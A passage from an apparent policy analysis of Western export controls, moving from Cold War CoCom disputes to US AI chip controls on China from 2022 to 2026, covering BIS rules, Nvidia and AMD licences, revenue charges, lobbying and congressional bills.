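Mastanduno's emphasis on American leadership fits both disputes. The allies had not agreed to control the pipeline equipment, and Reagan's stated aim was to change Poland's behaviour, not to keep a weapon out of Soviet hands. The Toshiba and Kongsberg sales, by contrast, broke rules that Japan and Norway had accepted for decades, so neither government could easily defend the sales.

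Scholars who emphasise coercion can also explain both results. Reagan softened the pipeline penalties within days of applying them, which supports Lisa Martin's doubts about the credibility of the threats. The penalties on Toshiba and Kongsberg had strong support in Congress, so Japan had good reason to take them seriously.

The two explanations imply different outcomes had Reagan kept the full penalties in 1982. European companies that needed American parts might eventually have stopped deliveries if credible threats were enough, but their governments would have kept ordering them to deliver if agreement on the controls was essential. The 1962 pipe embargo partly supports both explanations. Pressure made West Germany comply with a control it had not wanted, but failed with countries that depended less on Washington, and their sales undermined the embargo.

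Coercion explains less well why CoCom outlived American aid, or why it closed in 1994. American power was greater then than it had been for decades, but the shared enemy was gone. This favours a third explanation, that allies cooperated because they thought the controls made them safer. The closure isn't a clean test, though, because by then the United States also wanted to replace CoCom and did not use its power to save it.

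Allies seem to have enforced controls best when they agreed that a product was dangerous and all the main suppliers took part. American penalties could then make a careless government more careful, but they were much less useful for imposing a control that several important allies opposed. The evidence that Washington also had to set a good example is weaker, since allies complained about American exceptions for years without leaving CoCom.

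During this period, CoCom's members traded little with the countries their controls targeted. Communist countries accounted for only a small share of Japan's trade in the late 1970s, and the Soviet bloc had few goods to sell in return for Western technology. The Siberian pipeline was an exception. Hardt and Gold reported that equipment orders for it and other Soviet pipelines might reach $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession in some European industries. Allied governments ordered their companies to defy Washington in the dispute over the Siberian pipeline. CoCom might not have lasted so long if there had been many deals of that size.

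## How US administrations tightened and loosened the chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each government to decide which sales to refuse, so the AI chip controls have depended mainly on decisions in Washington. The Biden administration tightened them in four main rounds between October 2022 and January 2025. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. It reversed existing policy at least five times between May 2025 and November 2026, and none of the reversals needed a vote in Congress.

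The table's rows for decisions up to September 2025 come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The later rows come from official notices and law firms' summaries.

| Date | Decision | Direction | Legal form | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China | Tighter | Interim rule | China's military modernisation |
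| October 2023 | Wider definition of an advanced chip, more countries | Tighter | Interim rules | Closing loopholes |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more machines | Tighter | Interim rule | Limiting China's ability to make advanced chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Interim rule | Chinese access through third countries |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Notice to the company | None in a published rule |
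| May 2025 | End of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Announcement and an order not to enforce | Harm to innovation and diplomacy, complexity |
| May 2025 | Licence requirement for chip-design software | Tighter | Letters to companies | None in a published rule |
| July 2025 | End of the design-software requirement | Looser | Withdrawal of the requirement | China's agreement to license rare-earth magnets |
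| July to August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 and AMD's MI308 | Looser | Individual licences | Comparable chips already available in China |
| August 2025 | 15% of the revenue from those sales for the government | Condition of sale | Agreement with the companies | Revenue without harm to security |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, for a 25% payment | Looser | Social media post | Jobs, manufacturing, taxpayers |
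| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, with a 25% tariff | Looser | Final rule and presidential proclamation | American leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for more countries | Mostly tighter | Interim rule | Evasion through foreign data centres |

### Four rounds of tightening

The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm* (2025), the government worried that the chips might reach a "military end user" in China. One condition for a chip to be covered was that it could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia reduced that speed to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

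In October 2023 BIS replaced its limit on connection speed with one on performance density, or TPP per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. Chip designers can see from a published threshold exactly what they can still sell, so BIS needed a new rule each time it wanted to restrict the latest design.

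The December 2024 rule extended the controls further up the supply chain to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. Chinese chip makers have struggled to produce it. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List. In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The rule exempted 18 partner countries, limited how much computing power most others could buy, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea.

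Until January 2025, security officials pressed for each new control, and chip sellers mostly responded by redesigning their products. After that, the sellers had much more success in getting the rules changed.

### The H20, design software and rare earths

The Trump administration first tightened the controls in April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. In May BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, saying that it stifled innovation, was too complex and had damaged relations with other countries (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). American AI companies and allied governments had objected to the rule (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). At the same time, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips probably violated American law,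 because Huawei had probably made them with controlled technology.

Trade talks with Beijing then became a second source of pressure. China supplies most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, and had restricted exports of them. In late May BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, in early July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. The Congressional Research Service also cites a report that BIS held back other measures against China while the two governments negotiated over tariffs.

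Some former officials objected that earlier administrations had refused to bargain over security controls. Their objection has some force, because if Washington will trade a control for magnets, Beijing has a reason to restrict something else the next time it wants one removed. But BIS may have imposed the software requirement partly to have something to trade, in which case Washington gave up little by dropping it.

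The administration decided to allow H20 sales in the same month as the bargain, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason for the decision, saying that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better. Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, called the H20 far superior to anything China could make, and that some administration officials privately opposed the sales. BIS issued the licences in August, after Jensen Huang met the president.

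Beijing's requests also suggest that it had not bargained for the H20. According to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Chinese negotiators asked for looser controls on HBM, which Huawei needs for its own chips. They did not get this, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Pressure from the sellers therefore explains the H20 decision better than the trade talks do.

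On 1 November Beijing and Washington announced a one-year truce that suspended China's restrictions on rare earths and eased US tariffs. The truce included no concession on advanced chips, and Trump said that China would not get Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, according to The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). Five weeks later he agreed to let China buy chips from the previous generation.

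### The January 2026 rule

Huang met Trump in Washington on 3 December 2025 and argued that restricting Nvidia only helped Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS then had to write a rule to implement this. In January 2026 Nvidia's general counsel told more than a dozen officials working on the terms that he had met Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 January.

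The limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second determine which chips qualify for case-by-case review, and a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, passes easily. Nvidia's B300 has 3.54 times as much:

15,800 × 3.54 ≈ 56,000

Nvidia had also designed the B30A, a chip for China that is half of a B300. At roughly 28,000 TPP, it would fail the test too. The limits therefore admit the older generation but exclude even reduced versions of Blackwell.

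The applicant must then meet a number of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. The main ones are:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
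- The chips may not go to military or other prohibited users.
- The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited users from gaining remote access, and the applicant must list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, though it may test a sample of the chips.

An applicant that meets all these conditions gets only a case-by-case review, and BIS can still refuse. The new policy also applies only to chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre it owned in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial.

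The limit on quantity is less strict than it looks. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85% of them for use in the United States. Half of that is

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, brings the total to almost 900,000 H200 equivalents. The researchers estimate China's own production for 2026 at about 390,000 H200 equivalents, although the two forecasts behind that figure differ widely. American sales of the H200 had almost stopped growing by then, so the limit would not rise much.

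CNAS considers most of the other conditions unenforceable. Chips can move between users once they are in China, and the rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to report customers even when their government would rather they didn't. It is also hard to believe that the supply condition can be met. TSMC makes the H200 on the same production lines as Blackwell, and its chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, so making H200s for China would usually take capacity from other products. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change or exceed at any time.

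### Charging for a licence

The August 2025 agreement raised a legal question because the parties openly tied the payment to the licences. Trump said that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay 15% of the revenue in exchange for approval. Article I of the Constitution forbids federal taxes and duties on exports. It does not forbid user fees, but the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 USC 4815(c), prohibits BIS from charging a fee for considering or issuing a licence. The government would therefore gain little by calling the payment a fee, because the payment would avoid the constitutional ban but fall under the statutory one. The Congressional Research Service raised both provisions but did not decide whether the agreement violated either.

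Commerce read a similar prohibition very strictly in the 1990s, when it refused to make satellite companies pay for launch monitors.

The 25% charge of January 2026 takes a different legal form: a tariff on imports, which Trump imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. That section allows a president to restrict imports on national security grounds (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS requires testing in an American laboratory, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States. The importer of a shipment worth $100 million on arrival pays $25 million, has the chips tested and then sends them to China.

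In form, the tariff answers both legal objections, because it is a duty on imports and the importer pays it to customs rather than to BIS. But White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) points out that it applies to chips not intended for use in the United States. Unlike goods subject to an ordinary tariff, these chips enter the country only because the export rule requires it, and then they leave. CNAS says the two measures together amount to a 25% export fee, and that routing the chips through the United States may be a way around the constitutional ban.

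A legal challenge may never come, because the companies with the best claim to sue are the ones that want the sales. Moolenaar made a broader objection to the 2025 agreement that applies equally to the tariff: the government should not give itself an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied in Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) that the government could raise revenue and protect national security at once. Perhaps it can, but it is no longer a neutral judge of licence applications, because it collects the 25% tariff only if it approves them.

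### 879,868 chips approved, very few delivered

Licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the House Foreign Affairs Committee publish them when secrecy would be against the national interest. The committee used this power on 19 November 2026 to publish a large set of applications. The documents show that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips, about 26%, across 21 applications.

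Four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Together they had approval to buy 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. The list does not by itself prohibit such sales, but Chris McGuire, a former American official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that its licensing followed the January rule and that the rule had added significant security requirements.

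The total is close to the maximum that CNAS calculated in January, but the split between Nvidia and AMD is harder to reconcile with CNAS's estimates. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, lists three AMD approvals of about 75,000 chips each, or about 225,000 in total, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. CNAS estimated that AMD had sold so few MI325Xs in the United States that the 50% limit would let it ship only about 41,000 H200 equivalents to China. AMD may have sold many more than CNAS estimated, the licences may authorise quantities that AMD could ship only as its American sales grew, or BIS may not have applied the limit strictly.

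Even after a sale is approved, a buyer must still order the chips and Chinese customs must let them in. In May, according to Outlook India, roughly ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received one. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur reports that the records still marked the listed orders as "not shipped". Nvidia told Reuters that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

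Beijing was probably responsible for much of the delay. CNAS describes reports from January that Chinese customs had told agents the H200 was not permitted, while officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. So although the US government loosened the control on paper by hundreds of thousands of chips, the number reaching China through licensed sales changed very little, at least in the first half of 2026.

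### The case for selling and the case against

The administration publicly defended the H200 sales partly on economic grounds. Trump said they would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). Officials also argued that the risk was small because the chips were generations behind the newest ones (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)).

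Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the officials behind this decision had come to think that complete denial was speeding up Huawei's progress. They hoped that selling older chips while withholding Blackwell would slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the decision as part of a plan to "dominate" AI. Eleven months later, he published the licence records.

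Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* (2025) describes a letter in which Moolenaar disputed the evidence about Huawei. He wrote that the company's apparent gains came from a chip whose parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that its next chip, which Chinese factories would have to make, was likely to be worse. He also argued that total computing power matters more than the quality of each chip. This is a good reply to the claim that the H200 is old, since a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. CNAS calculated that the permitted quantity of chips would provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in use in late 2025.

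The licence requests are awkward for the administration because companies would be unlikely to seek approval for 3.4 million chips if Chinese customers could get comparable ones at home, even if some of the orders were padded. The low number of deliveries is also awkward. The strategic argument assumes that China will buy American chips and invest less in its own, but Beijing can limit imports to whatever quantity leaves Huawei with enough customers. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, seems to have recognised this problem by January, when he said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

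CNAS concedes that the American lead will still widen if American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year and exports to China stay fixed. It worries more that exports will grow, because chip companies will treat the H200 as a precedent and ask to sell Blackwell chips next.

### The November 2026 rule

The November rule deals with renting out restricted chips abroad, a business that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces to the early 2020s. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and many of their new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted this, but the administration dropped it in May 2025 without a replacement, which left the practice open for another 18 months.

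BIS announced the replacement on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP. The threshold applies to computing power available to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

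Suppose that a data centre in Johor rents the equivalent of 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Neither passes the threshold alone, at 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, but together they do:

900 × 15,800 ≈ 14.2 million TPP

BIS counts linked data centres together, so the operator can't avoid this by splitting the chips between two sites that work as a single system. Knowing little about a customer doesn't protect the exporter either, because BIS will presume that the exporter knew if the data centre's operator can't or won't say enough about who uses it. The only notable exception covers systems used solely to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, and the exporter must report them.

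Data centres that rent out chips may also need a licence, even if they never exported anything. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement can arise after a data centre has its chips, if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

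The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks diversion is more likely there. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless they involve only companies that Washington has already approved.

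The November rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule on small orders. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new limit of 12 million TPP as a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale. But BIS also used the November rule to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, removing its worldwide licence requirement and its controls on the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

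The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual disclosure that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. The timing suggests that outside pressure also mattered, since Huang had resigned three days earlier and Congress was investigating chip sales. The rule took effect despite trade talks, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In 2025, the administration had reportedly postponed new controls to protect its negotiations.

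### Whether BIS may regulate computing services

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was none of these. The November rule deals with rented computing power mainly by controlling the chips. Requiring a licence for a chip bound for a particular data centre resembles the older end-use controls, so this is probably the legally safest part of the rule.

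BIS has a weaker legal case when the chips are already in place. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if nobody has moved or sold the hardware. Its case for the 90-day provision is weaker still. WilmerHale notes that the provision requires existing data centres to get a licence without identifying the prohibition that the licence would lift. The stated consequence of ignoring it is that they may "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be counting on their need to buy more chips, which may well be enough to make them comply, however a court would rule on its authority.

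BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. It now says the requirement always covered foreign data centres in which such a company used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. Companies have a reasonable complaint if they built data centres relying on the ordinary reading of the rule and of BIS's advice on cloud services.

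### Five reversals in nineteen months

| Policy | In place | Duration | Effect of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January to May 2025 | 4 months, most of it never in effect | Looser |
| Licence requirement for design software | May to July 2025 | About 5 weeks | Looser |
| Block on H20 sales | April to August 2025 | About 4 months | Looser |
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 | October 2022 to January 2026 | 39 months | Looser |
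| Tolerance of remote access after the Diffusion Rule | May 2025 to November 2026 | 18 months | Tighter |

This count includes only decisions that undid an existing policy, so it leaves out new controls such as the H20 requirement. The H200 announcement and the rule that implemented it count as one reversal.

Four of the five changes favoured the chip sellers, as the theory of concentrated losses predicts. But the theory that the rules follow the president's wishes fits all five, including the last, which the sellers had no reason to want. Only the end of the Diffusion Rule came soon after a change of president. Trump's own administration blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within about four months. His wishes seem to have changed in 2025 and 2026 with his trade negotiations, his meetings with Huang and the scandal at Nvidia.

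The form of a control also seems to have affected how long it lasted. BIS imposed the licence requirements for the H20 and for design software by contacting companies directly. Within months it had withdrawn the software requirement and was granting licences for the H20. The presumption of denial, which was in published regulations and which officials had applied for years, outlasted a change of president by almost a year. Published rules may last longer because they create habits and expectations that are harder to change, although five cases are too few to be sure. The H200 was also a much bigger concession than the H20, so any administration might have taken longer to make it.

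American companies still need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, which was the central requirement of October 2022. Blackwell remains off limits, and neither the industry nor Beijing has got the controls on HBM or chip-making machines repealed. But the government will now consider licensing much more powerful chips. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370. Nine months later it would consider almost any chip with a TPP below 21,000, nearly nine times as much. In the 1990s, the civilian limit on computers took more than four years to rise by a similar proportion.

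## Lobbying, votes and public opinion

To loosen the chip controls in 2025 and 2026, Nvidia and its allies had to persuade the president and the Commerce Department, not Congress, which was much less friendly to them. Nvidia and the White House kept one new restriction out of the annual defence act in 2025, but in December 2026 congressional negotiators agreed to put three others into the next act.

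### Who wants what

Nvidia has made the fullest case against the controls. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*, Jensen Huang said after the H20 ban of April 2025 that American policy rested on the "clearly wrong" assumption that China could not make AI chips, and that shielding Chinese chip makers from American competition only strengthened them. In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD both asked the administration to get Congress to drop or change the chip restrictions in the defence bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

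Companies that make chip-making machines currently have more Chinese business to protect than Nvidia does. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that ASML expected about 20% of its revenue that year to come from China, while Nvidia had told investors to expect none.

Cloud companies have mixed interests. The large American ones buy huge numbers of chips, so they benefit when fewer go to Chinese competitors. Data centres in South-East Asia that rent chips to Chinese customers lose business under any limit on remote access.

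The AI developer Anthropic has openly supported strict controls. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it asked the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese developers had increased theirs only threefold. Anthropic also expected that "powerful AI" might be built by 2027 and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, so it wanted the controls to be strictest at the start. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls also help its business. BIS announced the end of the rule two weeks after Anthropic sent its comment.

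The security hawks in Congress come from both parties, and they can vote together for chip controls even though they agree on little else in AI policy. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records their opening statements at a hearing on 3 December. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wants the United States to win a race with China and said that if advanced chips were going there, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, also wants to rein in AI development at home.

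### What Nvidia spends on lobbying

Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from 4 to 34, according to federal filings examined in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, its largest annual total.

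Nvidia's spending kept rising in 2026. It had passed $2.5 million by late August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Companies file quarterly, so that figure probably covers January to June. Nvidia spent $2.2 million from July to September, which would bring the nine-month total to about $4.7 million.

Nvidia doesn't spend especially heavily on lobbying for a company of its size. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million. Anthropic spent $2.1 million, almost as much as Nvidia, and listed the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act among its topics. The filings cover every subject on which a company lobbied, so not all of Anthropic's or Nvidia's spending went on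 chip controls.

The filings also put no monetary value on Huang's meetings with Trump or on the time of Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Two people interviewed by CBS News said Teter sometimes telephoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler several times a day. A former official of the trade group told CBS News that Nvidia had come to dominate it and had vetoed even statements recognising national security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter is forthright and "engages in respectful back-and-forth". If the former official is right, Nvidia could speak for 20 technology companies while pursuing its own interests. In Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, one member with enough at stake may pay for the whole group's campaign, but Nvidia may also have decided what the group said.

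### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia had $44.1 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. H20 sales made up $4.6 billion, or about 10%, and the ban prevented another $2.5 billion of planned shipments, according to The Decoder. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion loss on H20 chips and orders it could no longer use.

The next quarter, with the H20 still blocked, Nvidia's total revenue rose to $46.7 billion. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that the company expected $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 sales the following quarter if the restrictions eased. Huang estimated that the Chinese AI market was worth $50 billion and growing by 50% a year, but he had an interest in making the loss sound large.

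By August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres as close to zero, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. Eastland reports $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Both can be true if most buyers of those chips were not data centres.

Nvidia can therefore prosper without China, but it would still gain a great deal from selling there. Suppose that lobbying costs C and raises the probability of approval by p, that approval would bring in revenue R, and that the company keeps a share m of that revenue as profit. The lobbying pays for itself if

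p × R × m ≥ C

Nvidia said that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would have been 71.3% in the April 2025 quarter without the ban. Subtracting 25 points for the government's charge on the H200 leaves 46.3%. With $5 million of lobbying and a $50 billion market, the necessary change in probability is

5 million ÷ (50 billion × 0.463) ≈ 0.02%

or about 1 in 4,600. If approval brought in only $2 billion, the bottom of Nvidia's estimate for one quarter of H20 sales, the answer would be

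5 million ÷ (2 billion × 0.463) ≈ 0.5%

or about 1 in 185.

These calculations make some generous assumptions. If there is only a one in ten chance that Beijing will let the chips in, the necessary changes are ten times larger, at 0.2% and 5%. And as long as TSMC's factories are full, each chip that Nvidia makes for China may leave it with one fewer to sell to American customers. The extra profit could then be close to zero, except on chips that Nvidia has already made.

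Five million dollars is a small sum for Nvidia, so the company would have reason to spend it on lobbying even if lobbying hardly ever worked. The spending is therefore poor evidence of influence. To show that the lobbying worked, one would have to know what Trump would have decided without it.

Donations are no easier to interpret. The trade group's political committee gave $2,500 to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who later introduced a bill to ban H200 sales to China. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Meeks has drawn attention to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the gift led to the approval.

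### The GAIN AI Act, 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have required American chip makers to serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

House and Senate negotiators then left the act out of the final text, which they released on 7 December (Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) summarises the text). Eastland reports that Nvidia had led the lobbying against the act, with White House support. Huang had met Trump on 3 December, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

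The negotiators were still willing to restrict some business with China. The same defence act contained new limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and Trump signed it on 18 December, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But the negotiators dropped the chip provision, as both the White House and Nvidia, the country's most valuable chip company, had wanted. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether Nvidia persuaded the White House or only helped it get something it already wanted.

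One idea from the bill survived in a weaker form in the BIS rule of January 2026, which requires that exports of H200s not delay American orders. But BIS decides whether an exporter has met the condition, and can remove the condition at any time.

Banks raised the defeat with Huang at the December 2026 hearing, after Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The filings show nearly $5 million for the whole year across all subjects, so the registered lobbying against this one bill must have cost less. Huang said he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it "detrimental".

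### The bills of 2026

| Bill | Main effect | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of the most advanced chips to China for a period and lets Congress review licences for others | House committee approved it 42 to 2 in January; negotiators accepted it for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad | Negotiators accepted it for the defence bill |
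| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chip-making machines | Negotiators accepted it for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license the rental of computing power | Passed the House in January; the Senate had not passed it |

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act soon after the H200 decision. His committee approved it on 21 January 2026. Only two members, the Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted against it, and neither explained his vote at the meeting (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). A third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted "present" and warned that "Congress is not a good regulator".

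The vote went against the wishes of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president. The activist Laura Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use the bill to "greenlight" sales to China. She misread it, because it would let Congress block a licence but not grant one.

The 42 to 2 vote may overstate support for stricter controls. The same committee divided along party lines when a Democrat proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, and Republicans voted it down. They were willing to give Congress a power to review sales, but not to say that Trump had been wrong to allow one. The committee's members also specialise in foreign policy, so they may care more about China than the average House member does.

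The Chip Security Act deals with chips that a company sells legally and someone else then moves to China. Its House sponsors are Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring system for advanced chips sent abroad, and chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that tracking could be costly, and an industry group that includes Nvidia called it untested and perhaps technically infeasible.

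The Remote Access Security Act could hurt Nvidia's current business more than the other bills, because Chinese companies already rent its chips abroad. In July 2026 Nvidia said that the act could have "a material impact on our business". BIS itself regulated these rentals in November, but the powers it used may not cover all of the new rule. The Overwatch text that negotiators accepted also limits remote access, so the restriction may become law even if the separate bill does not.

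### Why Congress would struggle to block a licence

The Overwatch Act distinguishes two kinds of chips and would itself ban sales of the more powerful kind to China. In January Meeks said that this would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban in the revised November text as permanent, but according to Eastland's later account, the version that negotiators accepted bans sales for at least 18 months.

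As introduced, the bill described in Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* would require Commerce to tell congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved certain licences for less powerful chips. Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, and presumably would if he wanted the sale. Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

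The congressional elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. If every Democrat voted to block a licence, they would still need

290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House

67 − 56 = 11 Republicans in the Senate

That is about 18% of House Republicans and 25% of Republican senators. It could happen, but they would be voting against a specific decision by their own president, and the Republicans on Mast's committee had refused to do that even on a symbolic amendment.

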